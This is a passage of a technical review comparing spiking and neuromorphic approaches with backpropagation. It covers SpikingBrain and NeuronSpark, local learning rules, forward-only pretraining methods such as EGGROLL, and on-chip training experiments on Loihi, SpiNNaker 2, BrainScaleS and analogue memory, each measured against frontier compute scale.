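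The converted model regained 96% of its MMLU score after only 3 billion tokens of distillation from the original model. Hard reasoning was more difficult to restore. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the reasoning version solved 33% of the problems, compared with 77% for the corresponding Qwen3 model. The team then trained the model on its own solutions, using the Qwen3 model to rate each token, which raised the score to 47%. This method resembles reinforcement learning and also ran on GPUs.

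SpikingBrain2.0 also explains why its designers avoid ordinary spiking neurons. Large-scale training needs parallel computation and numbers precise enough for stable updates, but a leaky neuron must process its time steps in order and outputs only ones and zeros. The designers therefore train a conventional network and add the spikes for inference. Neuromorphic chips would be of little use for this kind of training if they need spikes to save energy.

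Language models can even be converted to spiking models without further training. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, do this for Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by encoding their activations as spikes.

### How large spiking models really are

Tang and colleagues describe NeuronSpark, which has 1.16 billion parameters, as to their knowledge the first spiking language model of that size trained from scratch. A version of SpikingBrain with 76 billion parameters appeared a year earlier, but it inherited nearly all of its knowledge from an existing model.

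To build it, Pan and colleagues copied the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-7B, which hold most of its weights. In 21 of the 28 layers, the copies became 16 alternative experts and one shared expert. Each token passes through the shared expert and one other, so the model uses only 12 billion parameters per token. The copies started identical and diverged during 160 billion tokens of continued training.

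The resulting model takes as much storage as a large model but is less capable than a small one. Before spike coding, it scored 73.6% on MMLU, while Qwen2.5-7B, the 7-billion-parameter original, scored 75.3% under the same conditions. It was slightly behind the original on all five tests in the comparison. The model therefore shows that spike coding works on large models, but it doesn't show that a spiking network can learn at a size of 76 billion parameters.

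The table shows how far each run is from frontier scale. Its figures come from applying the rule of 6 to the new training only, using active parameters for the 76B model.

| Model | Method | Parameters | New training tokens | Operations | Factor short of $10^{26}$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronSpark | From scratch | 1.16 billion | 2.1 billion | $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 7 million | Tang and colleagues |
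| Largest run of the scaling study | From scratch | 2.44 billion | 7.1 billion | $1.0 \times 10^{20}$ | 1 million | Saunders and colleagues |
| SymbolicLight V1, larger version | From scratch, hybrid | 0.8 billion | 48.8 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ | 430,000 | Liu |
| BiSpikCLM | Distillation | 1.3 billion | 10 billion | $7.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 1.3 million | Guo and colleagues |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | Conversion | 5 billion | 14 billion | $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 240,000 | Pan and colleagues |
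| SpikingBrain-7B | Conversion | 7 billion | 150 billion | $6.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 16,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| SpikingBrain-76B | Conversion | 76 billion, 12 billion active | 160 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 9,000 | Pan and colleagues |

The rule underestimates the computation for models that take several internal steps per token. NeuronSpark takes 12, which could raise its total to about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$, and BiSpikCLM takes up to four. Even so, every from-scratch run in the table falls short of $10^{26}$ by a factor of more than 400,000.

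The converted models look closer to frontier scale because they build on much larger conventional training runs. Training Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary Transformer, took about $7.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and the continued training that turned it into SpikingBrain-7B added less than 1%.

### A different brand of GPU

SpikingBrain also attracted interest because the team trained it without NVIDIA hardware, on several hundred C550 GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese chip company whose engineers are among the paper's authors. Training ran for more than two weeks without interruption. The 7B model used 23.4% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate, compared with 25.8% on NVIDIA A800s in the same configuration. This suggests that MetaX's software leaves only slightly more of its chip's capacity unused than NVIDIA's does. The percentages don't show which chip is faster, because the two chips have different peak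 rates.

The model was trained without NVIDIA chips, but still on GPUs. The C550 is a conventional accelerator with separate memory, and training used backpropagation on dense batches. The result bears on whether limits on sales of NVIDIA chips can hold back Chinese developers, which doesn't depend on whether the model uses spikes.

The cluster was also far from frontier scale. Each GPU processed 1,558 tokens per second with the 7B model, or about $6.5 \times 10^{13}$ useful operations per second. At that rate, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take nearly 200,000 of these GPUs 90 days.

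## Experiments in software: local learning rules against backpropagation

All the spiking language models in the previous section got their weights from backpropagation, which neuromorphic chips handle badly. To train large models in a way that suits their hardware, these chips would probably need one of the local rules. Researchers mostly test these rules in software on GPUs, where memory and links between chips set few limits. A neuromorphic chip might use less energy for each update, but the same rule won't produce better updates there.

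### Small spiking networks

Results for spiking networks are hard to compare because each team chooses its own network, data and settings. Caviglia and colleagues built NeuroTrain, an open software framework, to run different learning rules under the same conditions. Their demonstration covers eight datasets, including handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images, spoken digits, and hand gestures filmed with a camera that records only changes in brightness. Each experiment ran for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with 10 trials to find good settings. The experiments took about 850 GPU-hours in total.

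The networks are tiny compared with language models. The fully connected network for handwritten digits has 256 hidden neurons and about 200,000 weights, and the convolutional network has only two convolutional layers. Some rules can't run on some networks. E-prop trains a single recurrent layer of 512 neurons where other rules train several hidden layers, so a difference in its score may come from the network rather than the rule.

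Caviglia and colleagues describe the accuracies as a snapshot rather than a definitive ranking. Some rules need custom networks or heavier tuning to do their best, and the team expects its own implementations to improve. Easy tasks can also hide large differences between rules. Al Mubasher and Awad cite an experiment in which STDP, which has no error signal, reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits.

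### Harder images, and a test for local rules

Al Mubasher and Awad collected the strongest results published up to 2026 for each family of rules and found that no strictly local rule had matched backpropagation at large scale. They call a rule strictly local if no error signal travels back through the network, even through random weights. They say their claim would be disproved if such a rule equaled backpropagation, with comparable training compute, on either the full ImageNet dataset (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories) or a GPT-class language model.

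The table shows the survey's best results for several rules.

| Rule | Sends errors back through the network? | Hardest test | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | Yes | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment | Yes | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Plain feedback alignment | Yes, through random weights | ImageNet | About a quarter of backpropagation's | — |
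| Forward-Forward | No | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2%, with ResNet-50 |
| Dendritic localized learning | No | Small parts of ImageNet | Competitive | — |
| Equilibrium propagation | Only through the network's ordinary activity | ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | Approaches backpropagation; 88.3% on the easier CIFAR-10 | About 0.6 points higher on CIFAR-10 |
| Predictive coding | Only between neighbouring layers | Tiny-ImageNet, about 15 layers | Approaches backpropagation | — |

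Weight Mirror and product feedback alignment come within half a percentage point of backpropagation on ImageNet. Both let the feedback weights adapt during training until they carry nearly the same information as the forward weights. A chip therefore doesn't need an exact, constantly synchronised copy of its weights to send errors back. But the errors still travel from layer to layer, and each layer has to store its activations until the errors arrive, so most of the memory and traffic problems remain.

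The rules that avoid this backward pass either do much worse on the full dataset or have not been shown to work on it. Dendritic localized learning, named after the branches through which neurons receive signals, is probably the most promising of them. It is local in time and space and has trained small Transformers as well as image networks.

In predictive coding, each layer predicts its neighbour's activity. The neurons adjust their activity to reduce the prediction errors, and each synapse is then adjusted using the local error. Under special conditions, these updates equal those of backpropagation, but one demonstration used about 100 times as much compute as backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation has a similar overhead because the network has to settle before every update. Al Mubasher and Awad found no result for either method on full ImageNet or a language model.

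A learning rule that passed the ImageNet half of the test would still be far short of frontier scale, since training a ResNet-50 takes roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, about 30 million times fewer than a frontier run. But in another respect the test is too strict for judging neuromorphic hardware, because a rule that needed five times as many operations could still be worthwhile on a chip that used a tenth of the energy per operation.

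### Direct feedback alignment on Transformers

Direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error directly to every layer, looked promising at first. Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) reported in *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* that its results were close to those of backpropagation on tasks such as recommendation and rendering new views of a scene. The gap was larger for Transformers, and they attributed this to design practices developed around backpropagation.

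Launay and other researchers later tested the rule on GPT-style Transformers in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli et al., 2022), measuring how the loss fell as compute grew. They found no scale at which the compute that direct feedback alignment might save made up for its worse loss. This is stronger evidence against the rule than a gap at one model size, because the comparison accounts for those potential savings.

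Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) recover much of the lost accuracy with a variant described in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*. They attribute the loss to the fixed random matrix, which does not adjust to the input. In backpropagation, the feedback to a layer depends on how later layers respond to the current input. They therefore attach a small two-layer network to each hidden layer. This network learns to predict the correct answer from the layer's activity, and its derivatives replace the random matrix.

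| Network, tested on ImageNet | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 69.2% | 44.2% | 61.3% |
| ViT-Tiny, a small vision Transformer | 73.6% | 0.7% | 66.3% |

These ImageNet runs only partly avoided backpropagation. Lin and colleagues divided each network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Using more modules lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small images, ResNet-32 scored 68.0% with backpropagation throughout, 55.4% with four modules and 50.5% with sixteen.

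When each layer or block has its own loss, training no longer needs even a broadcast error. Lin and colleagues note that poor coordination between layers, which Caviglia and colleagues describe as weak coupling, often limits this approach. The trade-off between locality and accuracy is therefore much the same with local losses as with a broadcast error.

The nonlinear version has not yet been tested on a language model. In such a test, its small networks would need an output for every token in the vocabulary, like the layer-wise readouts described earlier.

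### Pretraining with forward passes only

Most of the recent experiments on language models use methods that need no backward pass. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates the gradient using the weight perturbation described earlier. Evolution strategies similarly try many random changes to the weights, then move the weights towards the changes that scored best. Both suit inference hardware because they don't store activations for a backward pass. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured 8.5 GB of memory for forward passes through a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and about eight times as much for training it with backpropagation.

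The clearest negative result comes from the same paper, in which Ma and colleagues pretrained a 355-million-parameter model from scratch with AdamW, a common optimiser that uses gradients from backpropagation, and with a two-pass zeroth-order method, which uses only forward passes. After the same number of steps, the loss was below 3.0 with AdamW and near 8.5 with the zeroth-order method, which had made essentially no progress since the first few thousand steps. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. A loss of 3.0 means a typical probability of 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 8.5 means about 0.02%.

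The reason is the noise from all the other weights. Ma and colleagues compared the direction of each estimate with the true gradient, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 at right angles. For a model with $d$ trainable weights, the expected size of the cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

This gives 0.00004 for the 355-million-parameter model and 0.0000008 for a model with a trillion weights. The number of trials needed grows with the number of weights, as calculated earlier, and each trial takes more compute in a larger model, so the compute per update grows with the square of the model's size. Going from 10 million weights to a trillion would multiply that compute by 10 billion, compared with 100,000 for backpropagation on the same batch.

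One way to limit the noise is to divide the model. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) splits a model of 8.44 million parameters into separate experts, each with its own share of the text and its own loss, so a random change to one expert adds no noise to another's estimate. With 150 GPU-hours, two experts reached a loss of 1.76 nats per byte of text, while undivided models trained by forward passes reached 2.00 to 2.11.

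But the experts can't learn from each other, and splitting further helped little. With the total size held fixed, 256 experts reached 1.68 and eight experts reached 1.71, although the 256 used about 60 times as much compute. Much of frontier models' ability comes from learning from all their data together, so a large collection of tiny separate experts is unlikely to match them.

The best-known positive result is EGGROLL, an evolution strategy that Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues describe in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025). They used it to pretrain a small recurrent language model with 8-bit integer weights. With more than a million random changes per update, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained by backpropagation. This is encouraging for neuromorphic chips because it shows that learning is possible with 8-bit weights.

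The result is weak as a comparison with backpropagation. The Transformer used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which usually trains Transformers much better, and the two models had different designs. EGGROLL also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. EGGROLL did much worse with only two random changes per update, consistent with the failure that Ma and colleagues observed.

Ma and colleagues use forward-only hardware in a more limited role, to supplement backpropagation. A GPU computes the exact gradient by backpropagation, while other devices use forward passes to estimate the curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as each weight changes. The curvature estimate only determines how far to move each weight, so it can be much noisier than the gradient. With this method, a 770-million-parameter model took 3.9 hours to reach the loss that AdamW reached in 7.5 hours,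 after 20,000 steps.

That speed-up depends on a lot of spare hardware, because each step used 1,024 extra forward passes. Ma and colleagues emulated the spare devices on the training GPUs and assumed that sending data between machines would not be the main bottleneck. A neuromorphic system serving as the spare hardware would have to receive a new copy of the weights at every step, which is 2 TB for a trillion 16-bit weights. It would also have to represent the tiny random changes, which 8-bit rounding could erase.

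### Why fine-tuning is easier

Forward-only methods do much better when the model has already been trained. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter OPT model to tell positive from negative film reviews. Their method beat backpropagation by 3.1 percentage points in 70 steps, each using many forward passes.

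Sarkar and colleagues obtained similar results on reasoning. They compared EGGROLL with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and trains with backpropagation. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, using the same GPU for the same time. EGGROLL needed less memory and could generate 1,024 answers at once instead of 64, so it probably learned from about ten times as many answers. The comparison therefore shows a practical advantage for EGGROLL, but not that its updates were better for the same number of answers. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 13% to 30%.

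Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning can leave most of the weights unchanged. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their 355-million-parameter model by training about 790,000 added weights. By the formula above, this raises the expected cosine to 0.0009, and a given accuracy takes about 440 times fewer trials than in pretraining.

That can't be the whole explanation, because forward-only methods also work when they update every weight. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes MeZO, an early forward-only method, as supporting both approaches. The rest of the explanation is probably that noise does little damage when only a few directions matter, as noted earlier. A trained model already has most of the features it needs, whereas a randomly initialised one has to learn grammar, facts and everything else.

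Reinforcement learning also narrows backpropagation's advantage over local learning rules, because a single score for a whole answer is a noisy signal for any method. In pretraining, backpropagation can make precise use of the correct token supplied at every position.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning this way can make a model lose abilities it had before. If so, these methods would be a poor fit for models that are supposed to learn continuously.

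### The hardware lottery

Defenders of local rules can argue that the comparison is unfair because backpropagation suits GPUs much better than sparse local updates do. Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware, and Al Mubasher and Awad apply it to backpropagation.

Lin and colleagues estimate that the backward computation for ResNet-32 takes 3.45 milliseconds with backpropagation, 0.24 with direct feedback alignment and 0.78 with their nonlinear version of it. The estimates assume that all the layers can work at once and so count only the slowest one, which means they indicate what suitable hardware might achieve. Optical processors are one candidate, since scattered light can perform the multiplications by random matrices that direct feedback alignment requires. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern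 deep learning architectures* (2024) describes training a language Transformer this way.

The argument doesn't explain lower accuracy after the same number of updates. A GPU may take longer to compute a local update, but apart from rounding, the result is the same as on any other chip. Ma and colleagues compared losses after the same number of steps, and Lin and colleagues gave every method the same training schedule. Faster hardware would have brought the forward-only run to its plateau sooner, and direct feedback alignment would still have scored 0.7% on the vision Transformer.

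Faster hardware could help methods such as evolution strategies, in which more trials produce a better update. But GPUs no longer slow these methods down much. EGGROLL, developed by Sarkar and colleagues, gives the random changes a simple structure that suits GPU arithmetic. This made training about a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed of plain inference. EGGROLL still needed 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation for its small language model. In the most favourable calculation above, Hala Point uses about a third of the energy of a B200 GPU for the same number of operations. At that ratio, EGGROLL on Hala Point would still use about 60 times as much energy as backpropagation on the GPU.

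A broader version of the argument is harder to dismiss, because decades of work have adapted network designs, optimisers and training schedules to backpropagation, and few people have done the same for its rivals. *Position* (2026) makes this case for zeroth-order optimisation, which its subtitle calls "underexplored, not underpowered". The jump from 0.7% to 66.3% on the vision Transformer came from a better rule on ordinary GPUs, so there is clearly room for improvement. More research could also find models that need fewer trials, but for a dense model trained from scratch, the noise in forward-only estimates comes from the number of weights, whatever the hardware.

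## Experiments on chips: what has been trained on neuromorphic hardware

The largest learning experiment on a neuromorphic chip so far appears to be one on Intel's Loihi 2 with 384,000 adjustable weights, all in a single layer. A GPU had already trained the rest of the network. The largest network in these experiments that learned by backpropagation entirely on a chip has 164,000 weights. A frontier model with a trillion weights is millions of times larger than either.

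### Training only the last layer

In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a system that learns to recognise objects from video, one frame at a time. A conventional network, which stays fixed, turns each frame into 1,280 numbers. The chip has room for 300 prototypes of 1,280 weights each, or 384,000 weights in total.

A new frame drives all the prototype neurons at once, and the neuron with the most similar prototype fires first. Its spike silences the others and serves as the prediction. A host computer compares the prediction with the correct label and sends the result back. If the prediction was wrong or no prototype was similar enough, an unused neuron copies the frame's numbers into its weights.

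The chip writes each prototype only once, so the method is closer to storing examples than to gradient descent. A fuller version, in which prototypes keep adjusting after they are written, runs only in simulation.

The test used 40 classes of objects. After 25 rounds of video, the chip reached 90.0% accuracy. Replay, which stores old examples and trains on them again, reached 90.8%, and the best conventional method reached 96.2%. Each step of predicting and learning took 0.33 milliseconds and used 0.05 millijoules on Loihi 2. Replay used 341 times as much energy on the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots.

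Part of that difference comes from the algorithms. When Hajizada and colleagues ran the non-spiking version of their own method on the Jetson's CPU, it used 70 times as much energy as Loihi 2 and took 1.6 times as long, even though Loihi 2 performed more than six times as many operations. With only one frame to process at a time, the Jetson's GPU spends most of each step launching calculations rather than doing them. Pretraining uses large batches, which would remove most of the advantage this gives Loihi 2.

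These measurements also exclude the fixed network that processes the video. When an efficient 8-bit version of that network runs on the Jetson's GPU, the learning step accounts for 15% of the combined energy above idle, so moving only that step to Loihi 2 would save at most 15% of that energy.

The experiment also exposed a limit in the chip's learning circuit, which reads all 384,000 weights whenever it runs, even if only one prototype needs to change. Hajizada and colleagues suggest that future chips skip weights that aren't being updated.

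### Sending errors through several layers

A deep network also has to learn in its earlier layers, which is much harder to do on a chip. Renner, Sheldon and colleagues did this on the first-generation Loihi, training a network with 400 inputs, 400 hidden neurons and 10 outputs to recognise handwritten digits (*The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware*, 2021).

To send errors backward despite Loihi's one-way synapses and local learning rules, the group added a ring of 12 neurons, around which a single spike travels. Each neuron in the ring makes certain layers ready to fire, so the ring acts as a timetable:

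1. In steps 1 to 3, the image passes forward through the network.
2. In step 4, extra neurons compare the output with the correct answer.
3. In step 5, the error reaches the output neurons just as the hidden neurons repeat their earlier activity. Where the two coincide, the weight between them changes.
4. By step 7, the error has passed back through a reversed copy of the output weights, and the first layer's weights change in the same way.
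5. Steps 9 and 11 repeat both updates for errors of the opposite sign, because spikes can't be negative.

Each update changes an 8-bit weight by exactly one step, so no update is lost to rounding, but the chip can't make finer adjustments. The hidden neurons also receive only the sign of the error.

The network reached 95.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, and 96.2% in its best run. An equivalent network on a GPU was no more accurate and used about 100 times as much power on small batches. However, the task is too easy to show how much the hidden layer contributed. An earlier Loihi experiment, listed by Renner and colleagues, reached 96.4% by training a single layer of 19,200 weights on preprocessed images.

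Training on one image used 0.592 mJ above idle, about 240 times the 0.0025 mJ used by a reduced network that only ran the finished weights. By the rule of 6, training takes only three times as much arithmetic as inference. Most of the extra energy went to Loihi's learning circuit, and the group notes that hardware designed for this algorithm could be more efficient. They also don't know whether the error signals would remain useful across many layers.

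Other experiments have trained several layers on neuromorphic chips with rules that approximate backpropagation. Shrestha, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *In-Hardware Learning of Multilayer Spiking Neural Networks on a Neuromorphic Processor*, used local rules on Loihi. Renner and colleagues list this method's accuracy on handwritten digits as 94.7% and its energy use as 8.4 mJ per image, about 14 times that of the Los Alamos method. They also list a network of about 199,000 weights that learned on another research chip by an alternative to backpropagation.

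Backpropagation is easier on the programmable SpiNNaker 2. In *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2*, Béna, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024) used the chip to run EventProp, which calculates exact gradients at spike times. Several copies of the network process different examples in parallel. One core then collects their gradients, runs the Adam optimiser and writes the new weights back.

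The network has only 960 weights. It learns to assign points to three regions of a yin-yang symbol, a task on which a network without hidden layers reaches only about 64% accuracy. Its accuracy on the chip closely matched that of a software simulation. A training step took 61 milliseconds at 0.45 watts, compared with 6.6 milliseconds at 13.5 watts on an NVIDIA RTX 4070. The chip used 31% of the GPU's energy per step but took nine times as long. The GPU's low power draw suggests that such a small network left it mostly idle.

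Béna and colleagues used only the memory inside each core. The 2 GB of memory attached to the chip would allow larger networks, but the researchers expect errors from the simulation's discrete time steps to accumulate in deep networks.

### Learning from sequences and rewards

E-prop avoids storing a sequence's history by keeping a trace at each synapse. In *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* (2022), Rostami, Vogginger and colleagues used it to train a network with 25,000 weights to recognise spoken commands on an FPGA prototype of SpiNNaker 2. The network reached 91.1% accuracy. Training needed 680 KB of memory, or about 27 bytes per weight, compared with 16 bytes per weight for weights and optimiser state in ordinary mixed-precision training.

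Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues later ran the same code on the finished chip, as described in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026). Training took 500 hours, compared with just under two hours on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. They report that it used 52 kilojoules (kJ) on SpiNNaker 2 and 419 kJ on the GPU, an eightfold saving.

However, the saving depends on counting only the 12 of the chip's 152 cores that were in use. The whole chip draws at least 0.24 watts, or about 430 kJ over 500 hours. To achieve the reported efficiency, the chip would have to do other useful work at the same time, such as training more copies of the network.

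Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of correct answers. Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026) put both the learning algorithm and a simulated task on one Loihi 2 chip in *All On-Board*. The task is to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates of the future reward from each action in each situation. After every push, it moves the estimate for that action and situation towards the reward received plus 0.99 times the highest estimate for the new situation.

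The team divided the pole's angle into 6 ranges and its rotation speed into 12. That makes 72 situations with two actions each, so the table has 144 weights. They trained 1,000 agents on Loihi 2 and 1,000 on a laptop processor, with training runs of ten different lengths.

At best, 36% of the Loihi 2 agents learned to balance the pole, compared with 62% on the laptop. The Loihi 2 success rate peaked after 50,000 updates and then settled near 30%, whereas the laptop's kept rising until 90,000 updates. The team suspects that the chip did worse because of its lower numerical precision, less accurate trigonometric calculations and lower-quality random numbers.

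Each update was faster on Loihi 2, so the chip needed 51% of the laptop's time to produce the same number of successful agents. It drew 0.02 watts above idle, compared with 12 watts for the laptop processor. Including idle power, Loihi 2 drew 1.8 watts and the laptop processor drew 43, so the laptop processor used about 47 times as much energy to produce the same number of successful agents. A data-centre GPU running standard software used more energy than the laptop, because a 144-weight table offers almost no work to do in parallel.

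### Letting another computer calculate the updates

In chip-in-the-loop training, a conventional computer records the neuromorphic chip's activity, calculates gradients from it and sends back new weights. Analogue chips benefit most, because no two of their neurons behave exactly alike and weights calculated for ideal neurons work poorly on them. Training on the chip's real activity compensates for these differences.

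*Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) reports using this method on the first BrainScaleS system, which put its circuits on whole silicon wafers. Gradients from an idealised software network were accurate enough to train the network on the hardware. According to *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026), the wafer reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97% for the software network that supplied its starting weights.

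Researchers usually train the current chip, BrainScaleS-2, in much the same way. In *Scalable Network Emulation on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024), the chip processes each digit in 30 microseconds and each satellite image in 64. A computer then runs backpropagation through time with surrogate gradients and the Adam optimiser. Spilger, Mauch and colleagues (2022) automated this procedure within PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with *hxtorch.snn*.

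The computer still does most of the training arithmetic, so the method is mainly useful for making a finished model work well on an imperfect chip.

BrainScaleS-2 can also calculate weight changes itself, but researchers largely use this to study biological learning. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a detailed model of one synapse. The analogue circuits simulated the synapse's calcium level, and the chip's embedded processors calculated the weight changes, using random rounding to preserve small ones. *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware* (Spilger, Müller and Schemmel, 2024) provides software for describing learning rules together with the network that uses them.

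### Writing updates into analogue memory

In analogue in-memory computing, a training update has to change the conductance of the memory cell. The weight is usually the difference between that conductance and a reference value, so the weight can be negative. A voltage pulse of one polarity raises the conductance slightly, and a pulse of the other polarity lowers it.

This could suit backpropagation very well. The gradient of a weight is the product of the input on its row of the array and the error on its column. A common scheme sends random pulses along each row and column, at rates proportional to the input and the error, and a cell changes only when two pulses coincide. If the row pulses 50% of the time and the column 20%, they coincide about 10% of the time, the product of the two rates. Every cell in the array can update at once, and no circuit has to read or rewrite the weights. The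 array can also send errors backward, because applying the errors to the columns multiplies them by the transpose of the same weight matrix.

Real cells respond unevenly, however. IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* explains that pulses have less effect as the conductance approaches either end of its range. For a weight $w$ between −1 and 1, a simple model is

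$$\Delta w_{\text{up}} = \epsilon\,(1 - w), \qquad \Delta w_{\text{down}} = -\epsilon\,(1 + w)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size at $w = 0$. At $w = 0.5$, a downward pulse has three times the effect of an upward one. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a hundred upward pulses alternating with a hundred downward ones should cancel out, but they reduce the weight from 0.5 to about 0.06. The weight drifts towards the symmetry point, where pulses in both directions have equal effects.

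This drift biases learning. When a weight is near its best value, gradients from different examples push it up and down about equally often, and the resulting pulses pull it towards the symmetry point. The weight therefore settles where the remaining gradient balances the drift, rather than where the loss is lowest. Random variation between pulses tends to average out, but this bias doesn't. The symmetry point also differs from cell to cell and can move.

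IBM's algorithms build on an earlier method called Tiki-Taka, which uses separate arrays for gradients and weights. The gradient array receives the frequent, noisy pulses. If the reference matches the symmetry point, drift in this array only makes old gradients fade. The system regularly transfers the accumulated gradients to the weight array, so that array receives fewer and more reliable updates.

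An inaccurate reference adds a constant error to every reading. IBM's two newer algorithms remove it in different ways:

- Chopped Tiki-Taka version 2 regularly reverses the sign of the gradients it writes and reverses it back when reading. Suppose the true value is 3 and the error is 1. The normal reading is 4. The reversed reading is −2, which becomes 2 after correction, and the average is 3.
- Analog Gradient Accumulation with Dynamic reference (AGAD) keeps estimating the reference from recent readings, so it doesn't need an accurate one in advance.

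Both algorithms made far fewer errors than their predecessor, but only in simulation. Tayfun Gokmen, who leads the IBM work, says that larger simulated networks still perform worse than they should and that the team doesn't know why. The algorithms address about half of the known problems with the materials. Training can also adjust a weight trillions of times, and the memory cells degrade long before that. For this reason, analogue chips usually get their weights through the train-then-deploy pipeline.

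Experiments on fabricated devices are much smaller. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) reports tests of an array of 32 resistive memory cells, using batches of 400 identical pulses in alternating directions. The team measured how many levels each cell could hold, how far its symmetry point was from the centre and how noisy its response was. Such measurements make simulations of training more realistic, but an array of 32 weights is too small to train a useful network.

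### Designs that have not reached a neuromorphic chip

Some work on "neuromorphic" or "on-chip" learning hasn't used a neuromorphic chip. *ENCL* (Putra, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a local learning rule with a way of freezing parts of a spiking network so that it doesn't forget old tasks. They report that it uses up to 65% less energy than a method that rehearses old data, but they ran both on an NVIDIA GPU. The result supports the algorithm but doesn't show how it would perform on neuromorphic hardware.

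*A Multiplication-Free Spike-Time Learning Algorithm and its Efficient FPGA Implementation* presents a working FPGA whose backward pass uses spikes. The network on the FPGA has 1,880 weights and recognizes digits in images of only 8 by 8 pixels. The paper's better-known results, 96.5% accuracy on standard handwritten digits and 84.8% on images of clothing, come from software simulations.

*NeuronFabric* (Ukladchikov, 2026) proposes a chip for training Transformers in which each unit would store its own weights and Adam averages and update them in place. So far the chip exists only as software. A version with 334,000 parameters, trained on an ordinary processor to imitate Shakespeare, reached a loss of 1.54 nats per character, compared with 1.52 for a higher-precision version on a GPU.

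Storing weights in 16 bits and each of Adam's two averages in 32 bits takes 10 bytes per parameter, or 3.34 MB in all. That would fit in the 4 MB of on-chip memory on the FPGA Ukladchikov has chosen as the next step. At the same rate, a trillion parameters would need 10 TB, or the on-chip memory of 2.5 million such FPGAs.

NeuronFabric still uses ordinary backpropagation, so only its optimiser is local. Ukladchikov suggests connecting many chips by links that carry only activations. But to train a network whose layers are on different chips, those links would also have to carry back error signals of about the same size as the activations.

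### How far the results are from frontier scale

The table covers the main experiments. A dash marks a figure that the source does not give or that does not apply.

| Hardware | Task | Trainable weights | Learning rule | What calculates the update | Result | Energy | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Recognising objects | 384,000, last layer only | Local rule, each prototype written once | The chip | 90.0% | 0.05 mJ per step | Replay on a Jetson GPU: 90.8%, 17 mJ | Hajizada and colleagues |
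| Loihi | Handwritten digits | 164,000 | Backpropagation | The chip | 95.7% | 0.65 mJ per image | GPU: equal accuracy, about 100 times the power at small batches | Renner and colleagues |
| SpiNNaker 2 | Spoken commands | 25,000 | E-prop | The chip | 91.1% on the FPGA prototype | 52 kJ per run, cores in use only | V100 GPU: 419 kJ | Rostami and colleagues; Scholze and colleagues |
| SpiNNaker 2 | Yin-yang symbol | 960 | EventProp with Adam | The chip | Close to simulation | 27 mJ per step | RTX 4070 GPU: 89 mJ | Béna and colleagues |
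| Loihi 2 | Balancing a pole | 144 | Q-learning | The chip | 36% of agents succeed | 0.10 mJ per update | Laptop: 62%, 7.0 mJ | Nesbit and colleagues |
| BrainScaleS wafer | Handwritten digits | — | Backpropagation, chip in the loop | A conventional computer | 95% | — | Software: 97% | *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* |
| FPGA | Digits of 8 × 8 pixels | 1,880 | Backpropagation by spike times | The FPGA | — | — | — | *A Multiplication-Free Spike-Time Learning Algorithm and its Efficient FPGA Implementation* |
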